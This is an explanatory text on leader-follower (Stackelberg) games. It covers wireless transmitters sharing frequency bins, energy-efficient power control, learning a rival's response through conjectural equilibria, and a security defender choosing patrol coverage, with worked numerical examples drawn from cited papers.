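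The first-order condition from the duopoly explains why the leader moves in this direction. At the Nash equilibrium, shifting a little power between bins has no direct effect on the leader's rate. But for each unit the leader moves from bin 1 to bin 2, the follower moves half a unit from bin 2 to bin 1. This lowers the interference the leader faces in bin 2 by a quarter of a unit and raises it in bin 1 by the same amount. The leader has 8 units of power against 2 of noise and interference in bin 2, and 2 against 8 in bin 1. At the margin, the reduced interference in bin 2 therefore raises the leader's rate 16 times as much as the added interference in bin 1 lowers it.

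The leader risks little by acting with foresight here. If it leaves bin 1 while the follower is still at its Nash powers, the leader's rate drops by 0.059 bits to 2.585. Once the follower has responded, the leader gains 0.295 bits over its Nash rate in every round. If the follower takes one round to respond, the move benefits the leader whenever $\delta$ is above about 0.17, compared with 1/2 in the two-by-two game and 2/3 in the duopoly. The leader also benefits if the follower moves only a fifth as much power as predicted, whereas the duopoly leader needed two thirds of the predicted response when it raised its output to 6.

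### Why the follower gains more than the leader

The leader in the output duopoly produces more, which lowers the price for both firms. The leading transmitter uses its whole power budget at either equilibrium, so it can only shift power between bins. In bin 2 it acts like the output leader, adding power until the follower partly withdraws, but it has to take that power from bin 1, the follower's best bin.

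The total interference at the follower's receiver is 5 units in both equilibria. At the Nash equilibrium, 1 unit falls in bin 1 and 4 in bin 2, while at the Stackelberg equilibrium all 5 fall in bin 2. Noise plus interference therefore drops from 2 to 1 in bin 1, which carries most of the follower's data, and this adds 1 bit to the follower's rate. In bin 2 it rises from 8 to 9, which subtracts 0.17 bits. At the leader's receiver, noise plus interference in its good bin, bin 2, falls by less, from 2 to 1.5, because the follower moves only 1 unit of power in response to the leader's 2. The leader also loses the 0.32 bits it was sending in bin 1.

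In *From competition to coopetition* (2009), a conference version of the work, Su and van der Schaar describe the result as cooperative competition, because the foresighted user avoids interfering with the myopic one. This cooperation depends on the two users having different quiet bins. Suppose both have noise of 1 in bin 1 and 4 in bin 2, with everything else unchanged. At the Nash equilibrium, each puts 6 units in bin 1 and gets 2.059 bits. The leader now does best by putting about 9.7 units in bin 1, which pushes the follower toward the noisier bin. The leader's rate rises to 2.116 bits and the follower's falls to 2.043. When both users prefer the same bin, the game is much closer to the output duopoly, although the follower's loss is small.

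The follower can lose far more when the leader can take a larger share of the total resource. *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) examines two senders that route traffic through two relays with limited charge. When one relay is short of charge, the leader claims it in advance and pushes the follower onto the other. Even when the relays have equal charge, the leader gets about 64% of the total flow, compared with 50% at the Nash equilibrium. Near one end of the range of conditions examined, leading lowers the leader's cost by about 39 and raises the follower's by about 118.

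### When foresight gains nothing

In Su and van der Schaar's second example, the noise in each transmitter's noisy bin is 6 instead of 4. The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria then coincide. In both, the leader transmits only in bin 2, the follower transmits only in bin 1, and each gets 3.459 bits.

If each transmitter's noisy bin has noise $n$, somewhere between 1 and 6, each puts $6 - n$ units in its noisy bin at the Nash equilibrium. That is 2 units at $n = 4$ and zero at $n = 6$. At $n = 6$, myopic play has already separated the transmitters, so the leader has no power to withdraw from its noisy bin and the follower has none in the leader's bin.

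Foresight is also useless when there is only one bin. A transmitter's rate rises with its own power whatever its rival does, so both transmit at full power. Because the follower does this for any power the leader chooses, its response function is flat, like that of the firm that could produce at most 2 units. Su and van der Schaar conclude that the leader must be able to move power between bins to benefit from foresight.

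Even with many bins, a transmitter may gain nothing by committing first if its rival aims only to do harm. *Adversarial Water-Filling* (Tong, Tan and Poor, 2026) studies a transmitter that divides its power among channels while an opponent divides a budget of interference to minimise the transmitter's rate, as a worst-case model of satellite operators sharing spectrum. With the same logarithmic rate formula, the game has a unique saddle point, a pair of allocations that neither side can improve on alone. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the transmitter's best guaranteed rate is its rate at the saddle point, so it does no better by committing first than it does at the Nash equilibrium. The leader in the first example gained because the follower, in pursuing its own rate, moved out of the leader's way.

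Real transmitters send symbols from a finite set, which changes the rate formula. Tong and colleagues find that the problem then generally lacks the curvature that would guarantee a saddle point. If there is no saddle point, committing first could hurt, as announcing a specific throw does in rock-paper-scissors.

### When power has a cost

The single-bin result depends on power being free up to the budget. For a battery-powered device, a more natural goal is to deliver as many bits as possible per unit of energy. Lasaulce, Hayel and colleagues (2009), in *Introducing Hierarchy in Energy Games*, analyse this goal for several users who send to one base station on a single carrier, the equivalent of one bin. User $i$'s payoff is

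$$u_i = \frac{r_i\, f(\gamma_i)}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is its power, $r_i$ its transmission rate and $\gamma_i$ the ratio of its signal to noise plus interference at the base station. The function $f$ gives the share of data packets that arrive intact. It is S-shaped, close to zero for a weak signal and levelling off for a strong one.

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $\gamma_i f'(\gamma_i) = f(\gamma_i)$. The solution, $\beta^*$, doesn't depend on what the other users do, so every myopic user aims for the same signal ratio. When one user transmits at higher power, the others raise theirs to restore the ratio, which increases interference for everyone. Because the follower's power hurts the leader and rises with the leader's own, this game belongs with the advertising contest in the earlier table, and the leader should limit its power.

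Lasaulce and colleagues prove that the leader and all the followers then get higher utility than at the Nash equilibrium, that everyone transmits at lower power, and that every user would rather follow than lead. Suppose, for example, that two users send very short packets with $f(\gamma) = (1 - e^{-\gamma})^2$, for which $\beta^*$ is about 1.26, and that the receiver can suppress half of the interference. If noise at the receiver is 1, each user's signal arrives with power 3.38 at the Nash equilibrium. The leader does best by cutting its received power to 1.67, which lowers its signal ratio to 0.78. The follower still reaches a ratio of 1.26, but with a received power of only 2.31. Bits per unit of energy rise by 15% for the leader and 46% for the follower.

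Price competition produced the same pattern, with both firms gaining and the follower gaining more. Lasaulce and colleagues call their result unusual and say that only the leader can benefit in a duopoly, which is true when firms compete on output but not when they compete on price. With two users, von Stengel's theorem also predicts the pattern, because the game is symmetric when measured by received power, and a leader who holds back must then end up behind its follower.

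Without spread-spectrum coding, two users can reach an equilibrium below maximum power only if $\beta^*$ is less than 1. Lasaulce and colleagues list values from 1.25 for packets of two symbols to 6.47 for packets of 100, so the users need this coding, which lets the receiver suppress other users' signals by a factor $S$. With $K$ users the condition becomes $(K-1)\beta^*/S < 1$, so two users with 100-symbol packets need $S$ to be at least 7. Leadership helps most just inside this limit, partly because the Nash equilibrium is so wasteful there. The Nash powers grow without bound as $(K-1)\beta^*/S$ approaches 1.

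But the leader needs less information than in the data-rate game. Since all users aim for $\beta^*$, the leader can predict their responses without knowing their channels. It only needs to know how many users there are, that they are rational, and that they share the same $f$. The followers need to know the leader's received power, which the base station could broadcast.

With several carriers, following loses most of its advantage. *On the Two-user Multi-carrier Joint Channel Selection and Power Control Game* (Haddad, Wiecek and colleagues, 2016) studies two users who maximise bits per unit of energy across many carriers. The follower's best response is to use only the carrier that gives it the best signal for its power. If the two users have different best carriers, each uses its own, and it makes no difference who leads.

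If the leader and follower have the same best carrier, the leader can share it at reduced power, as in the single-carrier game, and both gain. It can also use its second-best carrier, or drive the follower off the best one by raising its power slightly above the level at which the follower is indifferent between staying and leaving. The follower is worse off if the leader drives it off a carrier it would have used alone at the Nash equilibrium.

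Haddad and colleagues find that leading is usually at least as good as following with two or more carriers. The effect of leadership depends on how often the users want the same carrier. In their simulations, average energy efficiency hardly changed when the users' channels were independent, but it rose by up to 25% over the Nash equilibrium when the channels were identical and there were four carriers.

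### Why the best allocation is hard to find

The data-rate example had a single unknown, $x$, and a rate that fell steadily. With more bins, the leader can substitute the follower's water-filling formula into its own rate and get an ordinary optimisation problem, but one that is hard to solve. The leader's power affects both its own signal and, through the follower's response, the interference it receives. This makes the objective non-concave, so a search that climbs to a peak may miss a higher one elsewhere. A concave function's slope never increases, but even in the first example the slope of $R_1$ rises from about −0.16 at $x = 0$ to −0.13 at $x = 5$, before falling to −0.23 at $x = 10$.

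In general, the only sure way to find the optimum is to try every allocation. If the leader varies its power in steps of $\Delta$, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bins, as $(P_1^{\max}/\Delta)^F$. With 20 bins, a budget of 200 and steps of 1, there are about $10^{46}$ combinations. Even counting only those within the budget leaves about $10^{28}$.

Engineers had already found a way around this for a related problem, in which a central planner sets both transmitters' powers to maximise a weighted sum of their rates. The method, Lagrangian duality, replaces each power budget with a penalty per unit of power. Once the penalties are set, the best powers in one bin don't depend on those in any other, so the planner can solve each bin separately and then adjust the penalties until each transmitter's total power meets its budget. The computation then grows in proportion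 to the number of bins. When there are many bins and the channel varies smoothly across them, the answer is the true optimum.

Su and van der Schaar show that a price on power does not split the leader's problem into separate bins. Suppose the leader adds power in bin 3. The follower moves power out of that bin, and because its total power is fixed, its water level rises and it puts more power in the other bins it uses. The interference the leader receives in bin 7 thus depends on its own power in bin 3, so the two bins can't be optimized separately at any price. Even for a given price, finding the leader's best allocation is as hard as the original problem.

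The dual problem would still give an upper limit on the leader's rate. Su and van der Schaar prove that when this limit is above the true optimum, it is below the rate the leader would get with no interference. But computing the limit exactly takes as much work as the exhaustive search, so it can't be used to check an approximate answer quickly.

### An approximate algorithm

Su and van der Schaar therefore settle for a local search. Their algorithm penalizes each unit of the leader's power by $\mu$ and works as follows.

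1. Start from the leader's Nash allocation and a range of possible prices.
2. Set $\mu$ to the midpoint of the range.
3. Go through the bins one at a time. In each, try every power level while keeping the leader's other bins fixed, recompute the follower's water-filling each time, and keep the level that maximises the leader's total rate minus $\mu$ times its power.
4. Repeat step 3 until the allocation stops changing.
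5. If the leader is over its budget, discard the lower half of the price range. Otherwise discard the upper half.
6. Go back to step 2 until the price settles.

With 20 bins and 200 power levels, each pass through the bins takes about 4,000 trials. In most of the settings that Su and van der Schaar tested, the algorithm converged within 10 to 15 iterations. They have no proof that it always converges, and the allocation it finds can depend on the starting point and the order of the bins.

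Later methods often involve similar compromises. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) presents a method for one leader and several followers that uses only the slopes of the players' cost functions. It searches for a stationary point, where the leader can't improve noticeably by making a small change, but this may not be the leader's best choice overall. The method also assumes that the cost functions are smooth and that the followers' game is strongly monotone, which guarantees that the followers have exactly one equilibrium.

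Other recent work on wireless networks simplifies the problem by solving for the followers' responses in advance. In *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications* (2025), the transmitter leads and a jammer follows. With formulas for the jammer's best signal and power, only the transmitter's problem remains to be solved. *Safeguarding ISAC Performance in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks Under Channel Access Attack* (2025) applies the same approach to a game with three levels of players, starting with the last to move and working up to the leader.

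### How large the gains are in simulation

Su and van der Schaar tested their algorithm on simulated radio channels with 20 sub-carriers (bins) across a 6.25 MHz band. Each transmitter had a power budget of 200, and the noise was 0.01 in every bin. They drew 100,000 sets of channels at random from a standard model in which each signal arrives along four paths, so its strength varies from bin to bin. They used only sets with a unique Nash equilibrium and compared the rates under their algorithm with those under iterative water-filling.

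| Setting | Strength of interfering signals (own signal = 1) | Leader's average gain | Each follower's average gain | How often followers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two transmitters | 0.5 | 38% | 45% | 95% of draws |
| Two transmitters | 0.25 | 27% | 32% | not given |
| Three transmitters | 0.25 | 34% | 10.5% | over 83% of draws |

With two transmitters and the stronger interference, the leader did better than at Nash in every draw. The follower also gained in 95% of draws, which suggests that cases like the one where both transmitters want the same bin are uncommon when channels vary independently, or that the leader usually has a better option than crowding its rival. The gains are smaller with weaker interference because there is less of it to avoid and the leader's choices affect the follower less.

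In one of the simulated channels, the leader puts a lot of power in bin 3, although it could immediately raise its rate by moving some of that power to bins 5 and 6, where there is less noise and interference. A myopic transmitter would make that move, and the follower would then adjust to it.

With three transmitters, the leader gains more than it does with one follower at the same interference strength, while each follower gains much less. This is probably because the followers still interfere with each other. When the leader withdraws from a bin, both may move into it and lose part of the benefit.

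An optimal leader could probably achieve more than 38%, since the exact optimum is at least as good for the leader as any allocation a local search finds. The follower's figure could be higher or lower than 45%, because an optimal leader might help the follower more than the algorithm does or crowd it more.

The simulated conditions also favour foresight. With an average of 10 units of power per bin and noise of only 0.01, interference at the stronger setting is typically about 500 times the noise. On a channel that didn't vary, two transmitters sharing every bin evenly would each get about 1.6 bits per bin. If each kept to its own half of the bins, it would get about 11 bits in each of those bins, more than three times as much in total. Keeping apart helps much less where noise matters more than interference. Su and van der Schaar also give the leader exact knowledge of the other transmitters'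 channels, noise and budgets, which a real transmitter would have to get from its rivals or infer from the interference it measures.

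## A transmitter that learns its rival's response by probing

A foresighted transmitter (the leader) has to know its rival's channel, power budget and response rule to compute its best allocation in advance. Parsaeefard, van der Schaar and Sharafat (2011), in *Robust Stackelberg game in communication systems*, point out that the leader can learn some of this by overhearing the follower's test signals and the reports that the follower's receiver sends back. But the leader can't measure how strongly its own signal arrives at that receiver, because the receiver sends out no test signal.

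The leader could also ask the follower how it would respond. Su and van der Schaar note that the follower has a reason to answer truthfully, since its own rate usually rises when the leader has foresight. But when both users prefer the same bin, the follower loses a little and may prefer not to answer or to mislead the leader.

The leader doesn't need any of these facts if it changes its own power and observes what happens. *Decentralized Knowledge and Learning in Strategic Multi-user Communication* (Su and van der Schaar, 2008) gives an example with two users and two channels. Each user either spreads its power evenly or concentrates it in one channel, user 1 in the first and user 2 in the second. Spreading is better for user 1 whatever user 2 does, so myopic users both spread, and user 1 gets 2.83 bits. If user 1 concentrates, its rate first drops to 2.12 bits. User 2 then does best by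 concentrating too, and both get 3.46 bits.

User 1 could discover this by accident if it waits for user 2 to respond before judging the result. Su and van der Schaar measure the value of learning by the average payoff over a given number of rounds. If user 2 takes one round to respond, user 1's average payoff is 2.79 after two rounds, slightly lower than if it had never tried, and 3.01 after three.

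### Two trial allocations

A transmitter that can divide its power in any proportion can't try every division, but it may not have to. In the first two-bin example, a leader with $P$ units in bin 1 and $10 - P$ in bin 2 meets interference of

$$I_1 = 4.5 - 0.25P, \qquad I_2 = 0.5 + 0.25P$$

once the follower has responded. These are straight lines, so two measurements in each bin determine them. At the Nash allocation, $P = 2$, the leader measures 4 in bin 1 and 1 in bin 2. If it moves one unit to bin 2 and waits, it measures 4.25 and 0.75. It can then work out that leaving bin 1 altogether would bring the interference in bin 2 down to 0.5 and raise its own rate to 2.939 bits, the Stackelberg rate. It still doesn't know the follower's noise or budget, or that the follower water-fills.

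The trial lowers the leader's rate by only 0.015 bits until the follower responds. The rate then rises to 2.784 bits, already above the Nash rate of 2.644. A trial in the wrong direction, to $P = 3$, would reveal the same lines but leave the leader with 2.512 bits for as long as it stayed there.

Small trials put less of the transmitter's payoff at risk, but their effects are harder to measure. A one-unit move changes the interference by 0.25, while a move of a tenth of a unit changes it by only 0.025, which a small measurement error could hide.

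### From a conjecture to an equilibrium

A leader that hasn't run any trials still assumes something about how its interference depends on its own power. Let $\gamma$ be the drop in interference it expects in a bin for each unit of power it moves there from the other bin. The true value in the example is 0.25. Suppose the leader keeps $\gamma$ fixed. After each round, it measures the interference, draws a line through the measurement with the slope given by $\gamma$, and chooses the best allocation along that line. It stops changing its allocation at the following points.

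| Conjectured slope $\gamma$ | Leader's power (bins 1, 2) | Leader's rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (interference rises with own power) | 3, 7 | 2.51 |
| 0 | 2, 8 | 2.64 |
| 0.02 | 1.44, 8.56 | 2.72 |
| 0.053 to 0.25 | 0, 10 | 2.94 |

If the leader estimates a slope of zero, it takes the interference as given, as a myopic player does, and the outcome is the Nash equilibrium. The true slope gives the Stackelberg equilibrium, and so does any estimate down to about a fifth of it, because in each case the leader withdraws all its power from bin 1. A rough estimate is therefore enough in this game.

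Every row of the table is a conjectural equilibrium. Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, define this as a situation in which all players' expectations come true and each player responds optimally to its expectations. Formally, let $s_k(a)$ be the part of the outcome that player $k$ experiences from its rivals, such as interference or a market price, and let $\tilde{s}_k(a_k)$ be what the player expects to experience if it chooses $a_k$. Actions $a^*$ and conjectures $\tilde{s}_k$ form a conjectural equilibrium if, for every player $k$,

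$$\tilde{s}_k(a_k^*) = s_k(a^*) \quad\text{and}\quad a_k^* \text{ maximises } U_k(\tilde{s}_k(a_k), a_k).$$

The first condition tests a conjecture only at the action the player takes, so the player's beliefs about its other actions can be wrong.

For the radio game, *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiuser Power Control Games* (2009) proves that such an equilibrium exists and that the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are special cases. The existence result is weak, since any Nash equilibrium qualifies if every player conjectures a slope of zero. There are also infinitely many other equilibria, as the table suggests.

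### When the follower drops a bin

The lines in the example are exact because the follower uses both bins whatever the leader does. If a bin becomes too noisy, the follower stops using it, and the interference graph bends at that point because adding more leader power in that bin no longer affects the follower.

In Su and van der Schaar's second example, where each user's noisy bin has noise of 6, the bend lies at the leader's best allocation, $P = 0$. If the noise is 8, the follower stays out of bin 2 until the leader has moved more than 2 units to bin 1. A leader that ran trials at $P = 4$ and $P = 6$ would measure interference of 0.5 and 1 in bin 2 and predict −0.5 at $P = 0$, which is impossible. The mistake is harmless here because $P = 0$ is still the leader's best choice.

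A bend can also keep a leader from settling. Let the leader's noise be 1 in bin 1 and 5 in bin 2, let the follower's be 1 and 10, and leave everything else as before. The follower now enters bin 2 only when the leader has more than 4 units in bin 1. A leader below 4 measures a slope of zero and moves to 4.5. There it measures a slope of 0.25 and moves to 3.75, where the slope is zero again. The leader keeps jumping over its best allocation, which is 4, exactly at the bend. It loses less than 0.005 bits by doing so, and it could stop the jumps by taking smaller steps.

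### Learning with many bins

With more bins, the leader's power in one bin affects the interference it receives in all the others. Suppose the follower uses $m$ bins and each signal reaches the other receiver at half strength. If the leader adds one unit of power to a bin, the follower receives 0.5 more units of interference there, and its water level rises by $0.5/m$. The follower then moves $0.5(1 - 1/m)$ units of power from that bin to the other $m - 1$, divided evenly. With 20 bins, the interference at the leader's receiver falls by 0.2375 units in that bin and rises by 0.0125 in each of the others.

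Those small changes even cancel if the leader takes the extra unit from another bin that the follower also uses. They don't quite cancel when the strength of the leader's signal at the follower's receiver varies from bin to bin, but what remains shrinks as the number of bins grows. Su, in *Informationally Efficient Multi-user communication*, therefore argues that one line per bin,

$$\tilde{I}^f = \beta^f - \gamma^f P_1^f,$$

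captures the follower's response well enough. Here $f$ is the bin, $\gamma^f$ the slope, and $\beta^f$ the interference that the leader expects if it puts no power there.

This also makes the leader's problem much easier to solve. Under the conjecture, interference in each bin depends only on the leader's power there, so a Lagrange multiplier on the power constraint now splits the problem into a separate subproblem for each bin.

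In Su's algorithm, conjecture-based rate maximization, the leader sets each line to match the interference it has measured and the slope it has estimated around its current allocation. It then finds the allocation that would maximise its rate if the lines were correct. The followers water-fill in response, and the leader updates its lines and repeats. The leader needs to measure only its total interference in each bin, so the method works the same way with several followers. Su says that if the algorithm converges, the result is a conjectural equilibrium, but this does not guarantee convergence.

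In simulations with one follower, the algorithm raised the leader's rate by an average of 24.4% over the Nash equilibrium and the follower's by 33.6%. With two followers, the gains were 26.3% for the leader and 9.7% for each follower. Full knowledge raised the leader's rate by 38% in a similar two-user setting, so learning appears to give the leader roughly two thirds of that benefit. The ratio is uncertain because the gains depend heavily on the simulated channels. In Su and van der Schaar's 2008 simulations, a fully informed leader gained only 16.4%, while the follower gained 74%.

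### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In the first row of the earlier table, the leader wrongly believes that its power attracts interference. It puts 3 units in bin 1 and gets 2.51 bits, less than if it had ignored the follower's response. While it keeps this allocation, its measurements can't reveal the mistake, because the interference is exactly what it expected.

Wellman and Hu found the same problem in simulated markets where agents trade goods. They added an agent that builds a model of how the others respond and acts on it. The system reliably settled at a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended strongly on the agent's initial belief. They write that "the strategic learner's actions tend to fulfill its expectations". Depending on its initial belief, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it hadn't tried to learn a model.

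This objection is serious for a leader that updates only the level of its line, but weaker for one that deliberately probes. The radio leader with the wrong belief would only need to change its power by one unit and wait for the rival to respond to discover that the slope it assumed has the wrong sign. It would get stuck only if it stopped experimenting or misread the results.

A player that probes its rivals can easily misread their response when they are experimenting too. Light and Wang (2026) study online sellers who each test two prices and fit a straight demand line to their own sales, without seeing their rivals' prices. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller acts as if its rivals' prices moved systematically with its own.

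The earlier price game, in which each firm charges 10 and earns 100 at the Nash equilibrium, shows how much this can matter. Suppose both firms always test their higher price at the same time. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses only 0.2 units of sales instead of 1, because its rival's increase adds back 0.8. It concludes that its price barely affects its sales. If both firms act on this estimate, neither wants to change its price once both charge 30, where each earns 180, the most each can earn when they charge the same price. If they always test in opposite directions, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 1.8 units, and they settle at a price of 6, where each earns 64.8. If their tests are unrelated, the estimates are right on average and the firms end up at the Nash equilibrium.

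### Beliefs that support cooperation

In the price game, the firms earn more because both hold wrong beliefs. In *Linearly Coupled Communication Games*, Su and van der Schaar (2009) propose using this effect deliberately, by giving communication devices beliefs that lead them to an efficient, or Pareto optimal, outcome, where no one can gain without someone else losing.

In one of the two types of game they define, a player's payoff is its own action, raised to some power, times a quantity that falls in a straight line as any player does more. The output duopoly is such a game, with the price as the shared quantity. Let $\lambda_k$ be the amount by which firm $k$ believes the price will fall for each extra unit it makes. The direct effect is 1. A firm that expects its rival to cut half a unit in response has $\lambda_k = 1/2$, and one that expects its rival to add a unit has $\lambda_k =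 2$. In a conjectural equilibrium, firm $k$ produces

$$q_k = \frac{12}{\lambda_k\left(1 + 1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2\right)}.$$

| Beliefs ($\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$) | Outputs | Profits | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 16, 16 | Nash |
| 1/2, 1 | 6, 3 | 18, 9 | Firm 1 leads |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 4.8, 4.8 | 11.5, 11.5 | Each expects the other to give way |
| 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 18, 18 | Efficient for the firms |
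| 2/3, 2 | 6, 2 | 24, 8 | Firm 1 exploits firm 2's belief |

Su and van der Schaar prove that every outcome in which all players get a positive payoff is a conjectural equilibrium under some set of beliefs. Conjectural equilibrium therefore predicts almost nothing in these games unless one knows the players' beliefs. In the duopoly, the outcome is efficient for the firms when $1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2 = 1$, so each firm must expect more harm from its own expansion than the direct effect alone would cause.

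They also work out when players who repeatedly best-respond to their conjectures, all at the same time, will settle down. In the duopoly the condition is

$$\frac{1}{3\lambda_1} + \frac{1}{3\lambda_2} < 1.$$

All efficient outcomes pass the stability test. Two firms that each expect the other to give way fail it. The Stackelberg pair, with a sum of exactly 1, just fails, so its outputs keep oscillating. Moving only part of the way toward the best response each time solves the problem for the Stackelberg pair, and small enough steps solve it for any beliefs.

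In the numerical example, three users send data through a shared server and weigh throughput against delay. With efficient beliefs, each sends a third less than at the Nash equilibrium, and their payoffs rise by 9%, 33% and 63%. They reach this outcome in about eight rounds without exchanging messages.

The last row of the duopoly table shows the weakness of this approach when players can change their own beliefs. If firm 2 keeps $\lambda_2 = 2$, its output settles at $(12 - q_1)/3$. If firm 1 probes, it finds that the price falls by only 2/3 for each unit it adds. It then expands from 3 to 6 and earns 24 instead of 18, while firm 2's profit drops to 8. The efficient beliefs are correct about the price at the efficient outcome but wrong about how it would change if a firm deviated, and a firm that learns this has a reason to change its output. The method is better suited to devices whose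 manufacturer can fix their beliefs than to rivals who learn for themselves.

A leader's aims determine how it uses accurate beliefs. Shiang and van der Schaar (2009), in *Conjecture-based channel selection game for delay-sensitive users in multi-channel wireless networks*, consider users who choose among channels and want short delays. A foresighted user fits a line to its measurements for each channel by linear regression. The outcome approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium if this user cares only about its own delay, while the system converges to a Pareto-optimal outcome if the user is altruistic.

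### Planning for errors

A leader that can't measure the follower's response exactly may still know how large its error could be. Parsaeefard and colleagues study players who choose the action with the highest worst-case payoff, given a known bound on the error. Their study covers errors in the leader's information about the system and in the follower's measurements of interference.

They find that errors in the leader's information lower its payoff and raise the follower's, while errors in the follower's measurements do the reverse. In their model, a player that allows for errors transmits less, which reduces interference for the other player, who then transmits more. The follower's caution raises the two players' total payoff if the leader's extra power helps the leader more than it hurts the follower, and the follower loses less by holding back than the leader gains. They also give a formula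 for the leader's allocation when the follower is cautious, which adds a correction proportional to the follower's error bound to the ordinary Stackelberg allocation. The leader can use this formula instead of solving a harder problem.

In the first two-bin example, how much the leader loses by being cautious depends on whether it can rule out a very weak response. Suppose it knows its interference at the Nash allocation exactly, but its measurement after a trial may be off by 0.1 in either direction, and it assumes the same slope in both bins. From a one-unit trial, it can infer that the slope lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Its best choice is to leave bin 1 even if the slope is 0.15, so it loses nothing by being cautious.

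A half-unit trial narrows the estimate of the slope only to between 0.05 and 0.45. The leader then keeps about 0.93 units in bin 1 and gets 2.79 bits instead of 2.94. If it can't rule out a slope of zero, it stays at the Nash allocation and gives up the whole gain from foresight.

The effects on the other player don't carry over to this example. Parsaeefard and colleagues limit each user's power separately in every band, so a cautious user can transmit less. The two-bin users always use their full 10 units, and a cautious leader only leaves more of its power in the follower's best bin. If the leader stays at the Nash allocation, the follower gets 2.644 bits instead of 3.474.

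A cautious follower also hurts the leader here. If the follower allows for one extra unit of noise in its quiet bin, it moves half a unit of power from that bin to the leader's, and the leader's rate falls from 2.939 to 2.747 bits. When both users prefer the same bin, however, the follower avoids a small loss if the leader is too uncertain to leave its Nash allocation.

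## A defender who does not know what the attacker wants

A transmitter that probes its rival measures the interference it receives in each trial, but a security agency that tries out different patrols learns only which target the attacker chose. The attacker also has more reason to mislead than a rival transmitter does, because the attacker usually gains when the agency loses.

In a security game, the leader is a defender with $m$ patrols and more than $m$ targets. It assigns the patrols at random, guarding target $i$ with probability $c_i$, the target's coverage. The coverages can add up to at most $m$. The follower is an attacker who watches long enough to learn the coverages but can't tell where the patrols will be on a given day. It then strikes one target. If it gets $r_i$ from target $i$ when the target is unguarded and a lower payoff $p_i$ when it is guarded, it expects

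$$(1-c_i)\,r_i + c_i\,p_i.$$

The defender has its own payoffs for each target and always prefers the attacker to strike a guarded one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used one to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used the other to assign marshals to flights.

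### One patrol and two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one patrol and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. The attacker gets 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B and nothing from a guarded target. If the defender covers A with probability $c$ and B with probability $1-c$, the attacker expects $3(1-c)$ from A and $c$ from B, so it strikes A when $c$ is below 0.75 and B when $c$ is above that.

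While the attacker strikes A, the defender loses $1-c$ on average, so it wants $c$ as high as possible. Just above 0.75, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss jumps to $c$. The best coverage of A is therefore 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.25, provided the indifferent attacker strikes A. Work on security games usually assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender can also ensure that the attacker strikes A by covering it only 74% of the time, which raises the expected loss to 0.26.

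If the attacker can't observe the coverage, the two sides in effect move simultaneously. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender still covers A with probability 0.75. With any other coverage, the attacker would always strike one target, and the defender would then always guard that one. But the attacker now strikes each target half the time, since only this makes the defender willing to divide its patrol. The defender's expected loss is $\tfrac12(0.25) + \tfrac12(0.75) = 0.5$. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.75 whether or not it can observe the coverage.

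Commitment halves the defender's loss without changing its coverage, although the defender has to resist guarding A full time while the attacker strikes there.

### When Stackelberg coverage is also Nash coverage

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is always also a Nash strategy if any patrol that can guard a group of targets can also guard just part of the group. Their proof starts from the fact that, in every security game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff.

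Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then add coverage to all of the attacker's favourite targets, in amounts that kept them equally attractive and still preferable to the rest. The attacker would strike one of the same targets, now better guarded. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy can't have been the best one.

A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can therefore use the same coverage in either case. In the output-setting game, by contrast, Bagwell's argument about imperfect observation cast doubt on the leader's choice. The defender also doesn't have to guess which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because in a security game any Nash strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the other.

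The airport meets the condition, but the air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which a single patrol guards either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to strike site 3 or site 4. The defender gets 9 or 10 from a strike on site 1, depending on whether it is guarded, and −3 or −2 from a strike on site 2.

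If the defender guards the first pair half the time, the attacker is indifferent between sites 1 and 2. It strikes site 1, and the defender gets 9.5. Guarding the first pair more often would send the attacker to site 2. But if the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender has no reason to spend time at sites that nobody attacks, so it always guards the first pair. The attacker then strikes site 2, and the defender gets −2.

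In simulations, Korzhyk and colleagues found that such cases are very rare when the attacker strikes one target. When the attacker can strike several at once, the two strategies often differ, even if patrols can guard any target.

### Learning the coverage from attacks

To choose 0.75, the defender must know how the attacker values the targets. If A is worth $v$ times as much as B to the attacker, the best coverage of A is $v/(1+v)$. A defender who thinks $v$ is 2 when it is 3 covers A two thirds of the time and loses 0.33 instead of 0.25. A defender who thinks $v$ is 4 covers A 80% of the time. The attacker then strikes B, and the defender loses 0.8, more than if it had divided its patrol equally.

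The defender can also find the right coverage by bisection, without knowing $v$. It tries the midpoint of the remaining range, sees which target the attacker strikes, and discards half the range. At 0.5 the attacker strikes A. At 0.75 it is indifferent and, by assumption, strikes A again. At 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125 it strikes B, and the range keeps shrinking toward 0.75.

Bisection gives an exact answer only if the attacker's values have limited precision. Suppose both values are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The best coverage is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and any two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/380 apart. After nine attacks, the range is 1/512 wide, so 3/4 is the only such fraction in it.

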